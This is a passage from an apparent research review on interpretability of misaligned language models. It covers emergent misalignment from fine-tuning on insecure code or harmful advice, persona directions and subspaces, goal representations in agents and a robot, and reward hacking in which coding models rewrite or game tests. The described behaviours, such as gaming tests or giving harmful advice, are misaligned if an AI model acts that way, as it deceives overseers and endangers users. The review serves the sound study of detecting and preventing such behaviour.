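Choosing latents by how well they steer avoids this problem but exaggerates their effects. Suppose 100 latents each raise misalignment by 10 percentage points, and random measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 100 will appear, on average, to raise it by about 20 points. Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank latents, choose among them and measure their effects, so the largest effects they report are probably somewhat too high. Vetter and colleagues chose the strengths of the random latents in their control for the best result too, which makes that comparison fairer.

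In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice while penalising any of 20 latents that moved further in the misaligned direction than in the original model. Earlier tests had shown that these latents could both induce and repair misalignment. On prompts that had not been used to select the latents, misalignment fell from 40 to 21 per cent with a moderate penalty, and to 2.8 per cent with a very strong one that also made 12 per cent of the replies incoherent. Results were better on the selection prompts. Penalising random latents worked much less well or not at all. These results are better evidence than steering that fine-tuning ordinarily uses these latents, because the penalty changes what the model learns, whereas steering adds a vector afterwards.

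### One concept in several latents

A dictionary can also split a concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a dictionary that might have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, even if the model uses the general concept. A related problem is absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive wherever a more specific one covers the input. The usual test for splitting, described in *Tree SAE* (2026), uses latents that detect a word's first letter. If adding another latent clearly improves detection, the concept is split. The several sarcasm latents in GPT-4o, whose directions are more alike than those of random latents, could likewise be parts of one sarcastic character.

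Split latents make it hard to test whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, much as backup attention heads do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three nearly perpendicular latents in Qwen and could suppress any one of them without harming the model's recipes or car-repair instructions. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 replies turned into sentences filled with placeholders, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the activations by the same amount in random directions.

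Similarly, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their model for longer, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties on the 20 latents. They searched again and found other latents in the same layer that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. This second route may not have existed in the original model and may have developed only because the penalty blocked the first. But the 20 latents were evidently not the only way that layer could carry misalignment. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced the layer's entire activation at each generated token with the original model's.

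## Do separately trained misaligned models share one persona representation?

Fine-tuning on either insecure code or harmful medical advice can produce emergent misalignment. If all such models relied on the same internal direction, that would suggest that the persona already existed in the original model and that many kinds of training can activate it. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice seem to have a lot in common internally, but models trained on insecure code, where this research began, fit this pattern poorly.

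### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions selected by Betley's team, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 preregistered questions. When the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the misalignment mostly disappeared. So the model seems to respond to what the examples imply about their author, and not just to the code.

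Many later experiments train models on three datasets from Turner and colleagues, which contain harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Researchers deliberately train these models to have a known flaw, and call them "model organisms". A judge model usually scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Misalignment rates are still hard to compare across studies, because the questions and judges differ.

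### One direction for several datasets

Soligo and colleagues (2025) claimed that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same misalignment direction in activation space. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the cosine similarity between the models' misalignment directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Two random directions in that space would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014.

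Removing one model's misalignment direction at every layer cut misalignment in that model from 17 to 0.25 per cent, and cut it by 90 and 78 per cent in models trained on other data. This is good evidence that the direction transfers between models. It also fits with OpenAI's finding that the toxic persona latent became more active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o its researchers examined.

But all the models came from the same original model, so the experiment can't show whether unrelated models would converge. The direction also came from models that were already misaligned, so it may have existed before the training, or the training may have created it.

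### A subspace from an untouched model

Nadaf addressed the second problem by finding a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote a reply under a neutral system prompt, then read that reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for code, medicine, finance and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference in each.

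The subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Random subspaces would score 0.0008. Some overlap is unsurprising, since the prompts drew the same contrast in every subject. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf built in the same way, overlapped more, at 0.801. But the persona subspace was mostly separate from style, with an overlap of 0.182.

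Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30 throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. The table compares this with the other interventions.

| Intervention | Misaligned replies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% | |
| Subspace removed from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Subspace removed from weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with unfiltered gradients |
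| Subspace added to the untouched model, highest usable strength | 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |

The injection results are strong evidence that the subspace is sufficient to cause misalignment. Misalignment rose with each increase in injection strength, from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of replies stayed coherent. The evidence that the subspace is necessary is mixed. When Nadaf removed it from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36 per cent (confidence interval 17 to 52). The fine-tuned model therefore seems to have other ways of producing bad replies, unless removing the subspace after fine-tuning is a weaker intervention.

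Removing the subspace during training also eliminated the behaviour the training was meant to teach. The model's score for giving bad advice on the training subject fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf computed this score from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that made the model uniformly well behaved would have lowered it. The edit may have either removed a misaligned persona or stopped the model from playing any bad character. Nadaf had a test of whether a model can still portray a competent villain on request, but did not run it on this model.

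The random control also has a weakness, because the random subspace had as many dimensions as the persona subspace but probably carried much less of the information the model uses. Removing four arbitrary directions out of 5,120 may have very little effect. A better control would remove a different subspace that matters as much to the model's ordinary replies as the persona subspace does.

A related experiment suggests that preventing broad misalignment need not destroy the narrow behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while removing a misalignment direction. Misalignment was 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 10.4 per cent in the control. They measured the narrow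 behaviour by the security of the code, so this measure didn't depend on the alignment ratings.

### Why editing the weights failed

Removing the subspace from the gradients should stop training from changing the weights along those directions, yet it had no effect on misalignment. Weight changes in other directions can still produce later activations in the subspace. For example, if training changes an early layer so that it represents every question as a request to a reckless adviser, later layers can produce the reckless persona with their existing weights. The comparison with the activation experiments isn't exact, because Nadaf's gradient experiments trained only the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream, while the activation experiments trained seven kinds.

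Nadaf also tried to repair models after training by editing their weights in three ways. One edit subtracted the part of the weight change that corresponded to the persona subspace. That part was only 0.3 per cent of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.

Another edit was meant to stop the writing matrices from putting anything into the persona subspace. When Nadaf tested it by injecting the persona at increasing strengths, misaligned behaviour reappeared at 0.15, the same strength as in a model without the edit. Nadaf then recomputed the persona subspace in the edited model and found that about 97 per cent of it lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear.

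Nadaf describes the subspace as having re-formed, but the test involved no further training, so the model could evidently still produce the representation despite the edit. All three edits used the same simple method to translate the activation subspace into weight directions, and those directions overlapped with the ones that matter for misalignment only about as much as random directions would. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this editing method than against the idea that some set of weights carries the persona. Nadaf also found a separate set of weight directions in which the harmful fine-tuning was concentrated, but never tried editing them after training.

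The effect of an edit also depends on whether it removes a component or pushes it below zero. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from 19 to 28 per cent. It rose from 24 to 50 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter version. Steering along random directions did not raise it in either model. They suggest that the training compensated for the push by moving the model further towards the persona. If so, the training relied on that direction, but steering against it was the wrong way to prevent misalignment.

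### Three shared attention heads

Two models could represent misalignment along the same direction but compute it differently. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) therefore looked for shared attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on one of the three advice datasets.

They first computed a misalignment direction in each model from 50 pairs of good and bad replies. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the direction. They used these measurements to rank 368 heads for each model. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three models. If the top fives had been random, they would have had about 0.001 heads in common on average.

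The models' shared starting point probably explains some of the agreement. Haseeb and Tahir also used the same 50 pairs of replies for all three models, and the medical model wrote all of them. The three directions may be similar partly because they come from the same texts.

To test whether the heads matter, they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output while the fine-tuned model wrote its replies. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads per model, each with as many heads from each layer as the top five.

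| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Restoring each top-five set of heads to its original behaviour reduced misalignment more than restoring any of its ten random sets did, and the replies stayed coherent. Because this edit adds nothing new, the result is evidence that the fine-tuned models ordinarily use these heads. The medical result is much weaker than the others, with an advantage over the random sets of 10.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2).

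All these figures come from 16 replies to each of nine prompts, which were unusually likely to produce misaligned replies. On a broader set of 168 prompts, the three models gave misaligned replies only 27 to 35 per cent of the time before any edit, so the heads could have a smaller effect on other prompts.

The reductions also don't isolate the effect of the three shared heads, since each set of five included two others. Haseeb and Tahir tested the shared heads by moving their outputs between the fine-tuned models. On average, the transplanted outputs restored 59 to 119 per cent of the effect of the target model's own heads. But the test only measured the models' preferences between fixed good and bad replies, and the models didn't write any replies themselves. The result suggests that the heads function similarly in the three models, but doesn't show that the heads would produce the same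 misaligned behaviour.

### Advice and code

The evidence for convergence so far comes mostly from models trained on advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared advice with insecure code, and also tested the same content in different formats. For instance, they turned medical questions into requests to complete a program, and insecure code into answers to requests for advice. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

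The table shows the average cosine similarity between the misalignment directions. "Aesthetic" refers to a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical and aesthetic | 0.80 |
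| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical and the same medical content as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical and aesthetic content as code | −0.12 |

The fifth row is the most informative because its two datasets contained the same harmful medical information, yet their directions were less alike than those for medical advice and taste in music. A direction that represented only a bad persona should not depend so much on whether the bad advice came in a sentence or a program.

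Li and colleagues also removed the directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28 per cent, so that direction clearly failed to transfer. The increase is harder to interpret because they did not compare it with removing a random direction, which might also have made the model worse.

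Drake and Eberstadt found a similar failure in Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent, but removing the code model's direction did not eliminate it. So directions from advice-trained models have worked in other advice-trained models, while directions from models trained on insecure code have failed in medical models from two families.

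### Does distance from the training data explain misalignment?

Li and colleagues think that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, and that calling it an "evil persona" is misleading. On this view, a model becomes most malicious on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training examples.

They tested this with 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance of each prompt from the training data as

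d = 1 − cos(a, c)

where a is the original model's activation at the end of the prompt and c is its average activation on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score how evil its replies were.

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the reply tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the replies were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. The same distances hardly predicted how evil the original models were (−0.07). In a separate study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

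The figure of −0.73 overstates how predictable individual replies are. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported only the layer with the best result. For the advice datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something malicious. This was not true for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain all the results.

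Distance also failed to predict the effects of small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how evil the replies were, but the correlation with distance was at most 0.12 in absolute value in the three models tested. A direction fitted to the evil scores did better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75.

Li and colleagues argue against the persona explanation mainly by comparing fine-tuning with prompting. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.75. With a system prompt instructing the original models to be evil, it was −0.08, and with eight examples of evil replies, it was +0.43. But the system prompt correlations varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma.

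This comparison doesn't rule out a persona. A system prompt instructs the model to play the character all the time, whereas fine-tuning may make the character more likely only in situations that resemble the training data. Distance from the training data could then predict when the character appears, and a shared subspace determine what it is like. Li and colleagues' account counts more strongly against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the model's usual character everywhere.

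### Where insecure code fits

Nadaf used code as one of four subjects to find a shared subspace, and the shared directions captured 89 per cent of the code subspace. This seems to contradict the results on code, but the code subspace came from telling an unmodified model that the programmer who wrote some code was reckless. The overlap shows that the model represents a reckless programmer much as it represents a reckless doctor, but not that training on insecure code activates this representation.

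Nadaf's own models trained on insecure code showed little misalignment. They gave misaligned replies 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models trained on the educational version, which was meant to be harmless. The first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version, but after adjusting for step size, a step on ordinary chat data moved it further than either. Nadaf accepts that the main results do not extend to LoRA training on insecure code in a model of this size.

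The training method could matter as well. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, LoRA training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B misaligned in 3.4 per cent of replies, while updating all its weights on the same data produced only 0.3 per cent. Bad medical advice produced more than 20 per cent with either method. They suggest that LoRA limits what the model can learn, so it relies on an existing bad persona to write insecure code, while full training lets it learn to write such code without the persona. This would explain why insecure code only sometimes activates a persona, but they tested it in only one family of models.

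Their results also raise doubts about convergence among the advice datasets. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two otherwise unrelated differences can have a high cosine because both lean towards those directions. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. After whitening, the cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest remaining cosine between any two datasets was 0.27, for code and medicine. If the datasets simply divided into advice and code, the largest cosine would be between two advice datasets.

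For comparison, repeating the insecure-code training with different random seeds gave whitened cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that each dataset has a largely separate direction in a partly shared subspace. Soligo and colleagues' finding that one model's direction removed most of the misalignment in others still holds, because that test measured behaviour. But the whitened results mean that high cosines alone are poor evidence of a shared persona.

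In another test, they distinguished a persona that can cause misalignment from the one a fine-tuned model uses. They built a persona vector from prompts, with no harmful fine-tuning, much as Chen and colleagues had done. Adding it made all three models they tried misaligned, but removing it from the medical model did not help. After its removal, 27.3 per cent of replies were misaligned, compared with 10.1 per cent when they removed the model's own direction. Removing Nadaf's prompt-based subspace worked better, but eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

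If every fine-tuned model had the same bad persona at a different strength, the models should misbehave in similar ways. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models trained on 13 datasets. Some models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment differed greatly in which behaviours they showed. These differences are easier to explain if the models share only part of a representation, although a single persona could also appear differently in different contexts.

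There is even less evidence that unrelated models share a direction. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four small models from different families on insecure code, then learned linear maps between their activation spaces. Subtracting a direction translated from Qwen reduced Llama's bad replies from 79 to 33 out of 115. Random or perpendicular directions had comparable effects in all such cases, so the result does not support a shared persona. Replies also counted as bad simply for containing code nobody had asked for, which is a poor measure of malice.

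### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

A persona may be easier to find in a model organism than in a model with ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were finetuned from. Six were emergently misaligned, and the others had learned things like false facts or a secret word. For each pair, the researchers averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of random web text unrelated to the training.

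The difference still revealed what the model had learned. A model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when the difference was added to its activations and it was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent that could examine these differences and ask five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

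Minder and colleagues think this is overfitting. If every training example concerns finance, a model can improve its predictions by representing finance no matter what the user asks. In models trained on false facts, undoing the change along the trace made predictions worse on the training data but, in two of the three models tested, improved them on ordinary web text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, though the models sometimes learned the false facts less well.

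A direction computed by comparing a fine-tuned model with its original will include this trace along with any persona. Models trained on three kinds of advice might all have a trace of giving advice, and their directions would then look alike even if their personas differed. Comparing good and bad replies within the same fine-tuned model, as Haseeb and Tahir did, should cancel much of a trace that is constant across replies. Nadaf's method avoids the trace altogether by starting from the original model.

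Minder and colleagues' tests detected little or no trace of the kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. A harmful persona that developed during such training might therefore be much harder to find than the ones in these model organisms, and its representation might not be concentrated in a few directions or heads.

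## Can a model's goal be located and replaced?

Researchers can change the operation a model performs on a word, the tool it calls and the task a robot carries out. Goals in Abel and Ho's sense are harder to find, because a goal has to select many different actions and take account of new information. There is less evidence for goals than for personas, and most of the experiments state the goal in the prompt.

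### A task carried by a vector

A language model can pick up a task from examples. Given "hot, cold; big, small; fast", it will probably continue with "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines which part of the model carries the task.

They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts that demonstrated the same task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. They kept the heads that most increased the probability of the right answer across many tasks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept ten. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

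v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

The researchers added this vector at the last token of prompts that contained a single word and no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in Llama 2 70B. They counted only words that the model handled correctly when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it gave the opposite of x 0.3 per cent of the time without the vector and 67.7 per cent with it.

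This is good evidence of sufficiency and transfer, but a function vector differs from a goal because it specifies an operation that the model can finish in a word or two, without choosing between ways of reaching an outcome. Todd and colleagues had some success adding function vectors together to produce combined tasks. However, the sum only specifies a more complicated operation, whereas combining goals leads to a new plan.

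### The maze and the cheese

An early attempt to edit a goal used a maze-solving network rather than a language model. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Three measures of distance correctly predicted where it went in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese.

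A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

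They could also often send the network to a chosen part of the maze by setting just one of the 32,768 activations, the one matching that location, to a high value. In small mazes without cheese, the typical probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Real cheese attracted the network more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

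The channels that Mini and colleagues call goal representations record where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than a goal. After an edit, the network still seeks cheese but has the wrong information about where it is. It sometimes didn't go to the edited location, just as it sometimes didn't go to real cheese. To replace the goal, an edit would have to make the network seek something else while its information about the cheese stayed correct.

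### Planning a rhyme

If a model writing a rhyming couplet prepares the second line's rhyme before starting that line, it represents an outcome several words ahead. This is closer to having a goal than an operation on a single word would be. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for such preparation in 14 models from three families.

They first trained probes to predict the second line's last word from the activation at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the token after it. They then patched activations from one run into another. For example, when the first line ended in "fright", they copied in activations from a run where it ended in "fear" and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of patching one token position at every layer.

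| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyming word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break. The other large models also had it there but still relied on the rhyming word itself. Probing alone would have made all three model families appear to plan in the same place.

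In Gemma 3 27B, the effect of patching the rhyming word fell sharply around layer 30, while the effect of patching the line break rose to 63 per cent at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any one head alone had no measurable effect. When they patched all five with only the information that came from the rhyming word, the new rhyme appeared 57 per cent of the time, while random sets of heads never produced it. The evidence comes from only five pairs of prompts, and at layer 33 the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs.

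In this model, researchers can locate and replace a represented outcome. It is less clear that the outcome guides the earlier words in the line, because the score depends only on whether the line ends in the new rhyme. A model that looked up the required sound only at the end of the line would score equally well.

### Choosing a tool

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a calendar or a weather service. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to switch a model's call from one tool to another by adding a steering vector once, before the model wrote anything. To make the vector, they averaged the activation at the last prompt token over two or three requests for each tool, then took the difference between the two averages. This switched the call for 56 to 78 per cent of 210 ordered pairs of tools in eight models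 with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs.

They ran this test at the last layer, where the edit can change only the first token of the answer. Steering therefore could not turn a call to get_weather into a call to get_news, since both names begin with "get". Writing the target name's first token directly switched more pairs than steering did.

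In the middle layers, the vector captures part of the model's choice of tool before the choice is expressed as a word. Wu and colleagues removed the parts of the vector that directly raised the scores of tool names, then restored its length. At the middle layers where steering had the clearest advantage over raising the score, 92 to 100 per cent of the switches survived. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched.

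Wu and colleagues steered a model's choice of tool for its next step. Nothing suggests that a model steered from the weather tool to the calendar tool now aimed to arrange a meeting. The original request remained in the prompt, and most of the target tools did not suit it. Some models filled in details that fitted the new tool, but they did much the same when the researchers just gave them the tool's name. Wu and colleagues have not tested steering in an agent working through a whole task.

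### A target that probes can find but patches cannot move

Arghal and colleagues studied an agent that has to reach a target square in a maze one move at a time, so its goal lasts longer than a tool call. They trained probes to recover the contents of every square from activations just before the model began to reason. A probe that was a small neural network identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, compared with only 39 per cent for a linear probe in 11 × 11 mazes. Even in the largest mazes, the recovered target position was on average less than two squares from the true one.

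The recovered maps also helped explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the recovered map. This suggests that the agent was often pursuing the target with poor information about the maze.

To test whether the model used this information, they made pairs of mazes that differed in either the agent's or the target's position, so that no move was right in both. They copied activations from one run into the other at four sites: all the maze's tokens, only the changed squares, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it. When they patched layers 7, 15 and 23 one at a time, none of the 456 patches changed the model's move. Patching all layers at once changed the move, but only at the maze's tokens or at the token just before the action.

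The successful patches add little, because replacing the maze's tokens at every layer is almost the same as showing the model the other maze, and at the token just before the action, the last layer alone determines what comes next. The failed patches don't show that the model ignores the target's position, since a patch at one layer leaves other copies of that information in place. Even a successful patch would have changed only the model's information about where the target was. The instruction to reach the target would have stayed the same, as the network's attraction to cheese did.

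### What the model has already written

The text a model writes before it acts can also carry its decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it name a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning.

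The researchers then combined the prompt from one position in the maze with reasoning that the model had written at another. The model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fit the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from the position in the prompt. Adding one sentence asserting that another move was correct often changed the model's choice. This worked every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

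Edits to the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens had much weaker effects. Adding a vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random vector of the same length. Replacing a small subspace of the activations with the one from another run never produced the intended move. Replacing the whole activation at all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer.

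This is poor evidence about goals, though it may be informative about steering. Okcu and colleagues chose these tokens because a probe could detect how settled the model's choice was at those positions, which is different from what the choice was or what it was for. They also had no vector known to work in this model, so they could not check that their method would have detected a real effect. The strong influence of the text suggests that Arghal and colleagues' patches after the reasoning failed partly because the finished reasoning was still in the model's context.

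Okcu and colleagues came closer to locating a goal when they tried to recover from the activations how much the agent valued each state of the maze. The recovered values predicted 29.2 per cent of the agent's moves in new cases before it reasoned and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves. The signal is weak, and they did not edit these values in the activations.

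### Redirecting a robot

The clearest example of replacing a whole task comes from OpenVLA, a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements as tokens. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tested it in a simulated scene with ten possible tasks, such as putting a bowl on the stove. The scene was the same for every task, so only the instruction determined what the robot should do.

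The researchers first patched in activations from a run with a different instruction. At layer 8, patching the words that differed moved the robot's first action token 94 per cent of the way to the other task. From layer 16 onwards, patching those words moved it only 18 per cent of the way, while patching the last prompt token moved it 77 per cent. So the information needed for the first action passes from the instruction to the last prompt token between layers 8 and 16.

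Next, the researchers used other episodes to compute fixed vectors from the average difference between two instructions. Adding these vectors at the instruction's tokens in layer 8 made the robot carry out the other task in 12 of 18 attempts. Fixed vectors at layers 12 to 20, and patches that acted only before the first action token, failed to redirect the robot in all 158 attempts, because each movement consists of several tokens produced in sequence. A patch at the last prompt token in layer 16 changed the first part of the movement almost completely but barely affected the rest, because later action tokens could still attend to the original instruction. Patching every action token at layer 24 made the robot switch tasks in 15 of 18 attempts.

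These are small samples from three pairs of tasks, and 0 out of 18 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18 per cent. But the edit at layer 8 is better evidence of a goal than a steered tool call, because it changed what the robot achieved over a long series of movements, each chosen in response to a new image.

Other results suggest that the vector might select a practised routine. OpenVLA had trained on these ten tasks. When Srivastava and Aqlan gave it new combinations of objects and places, it carried out a similar training task instead in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance putting the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese. When they changed the instruction partway through a task, the robot followed the new one only 35 per cent of the time, and more often it stalled. This would be expected if the robot had learned ten routines and could start each one only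 from the beginning. Success varied greatly with the pair of tasks, so the robot may have been more flexible for some pairs than for others.

When told not to do a task, the robot also did it in 95 of 120 attempts and stalled in the other 25. A probe for the robot's goal gave similar readings for an instruction and its negation, although another probe could easily detect the word "not" in early layers. The training instructions had contained no negations. This is an actual example of the problem Chalmers raised about orders to kill and orders not to kill. A representation can identify the task an instruction names without recording whether the instruction is to do it or not to do it.

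### Is reward hacking a goal or a habit?

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure, as when a coding agent edits tests until they pass. If a model did this because it represented a high score as an outcome to bring about, a direction for reward hacking might be a direction for a goal.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B coding problems with deliberately faulty tests that no honest solution could pass. They computed a direction that separated reasoning in which the model planned a hack from reasoning in which it declined to. While the model reasoned, they applied activation capping at layer 35, this time as an upper limit on the component along that direction. Capping reduced the share of impossible problems the model hacked from 27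 per cent to 3 per cent or less, with no significant change in how many ordinary problems it solved.

The direction also reduced hacking in tasks written in ordinary language rather than code, once the researchers had adjusted the strength of the edit on separate examples. When the model wrote stories in which someone asks the protagonist an awkward question, steering it towards hacking made the protagonists lie more often. A fictional character's lie earns the model no reward, so the direction seems to represent something like dishonesty, a trait that might lead a model to cheat in pursuit of many different goals.

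Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built a direction for the concept of a shortcut from pairs of sentences unrelated to code. In one pair, both speakers know that a metric rewards closing support tickets, but one plans to close them without fixing anything and the other plans to fix the problem. The sentences differ in how the speaker plans to get a high score, so the direction was unlikely to isolate the desire for a high score.

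They then trained two small models by reinforcement learning on coding problems and let the models rewrite the tests. The shortcut direction separated hacked answers from others with a score of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored 51 to 57. Training hardly changed the shortcut direction, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the one in the original model. The models seem to have moved further along a direction they already had.

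When Wu and Tang removed the direction while the models generated their answers, the rate of hacking fell only from 99.9 to 72.3 per cent in one model and from 78.9 to 53.4 per cent in the other. So the direction is a good warning sign, but the models can hack without it. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026), which subtracts a similar direction in agents, also treats the edit as a test of the mechanism, not a complete remedy.

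During training, the models first rewrote the tests but included checks that their own solutions failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, and when that earned too little reward, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with code that only printed a message. Reinforcement learning can produce this seemingly purposeful sequence in a model that has only habits, because it strengthens whatever behavior has earned reward.

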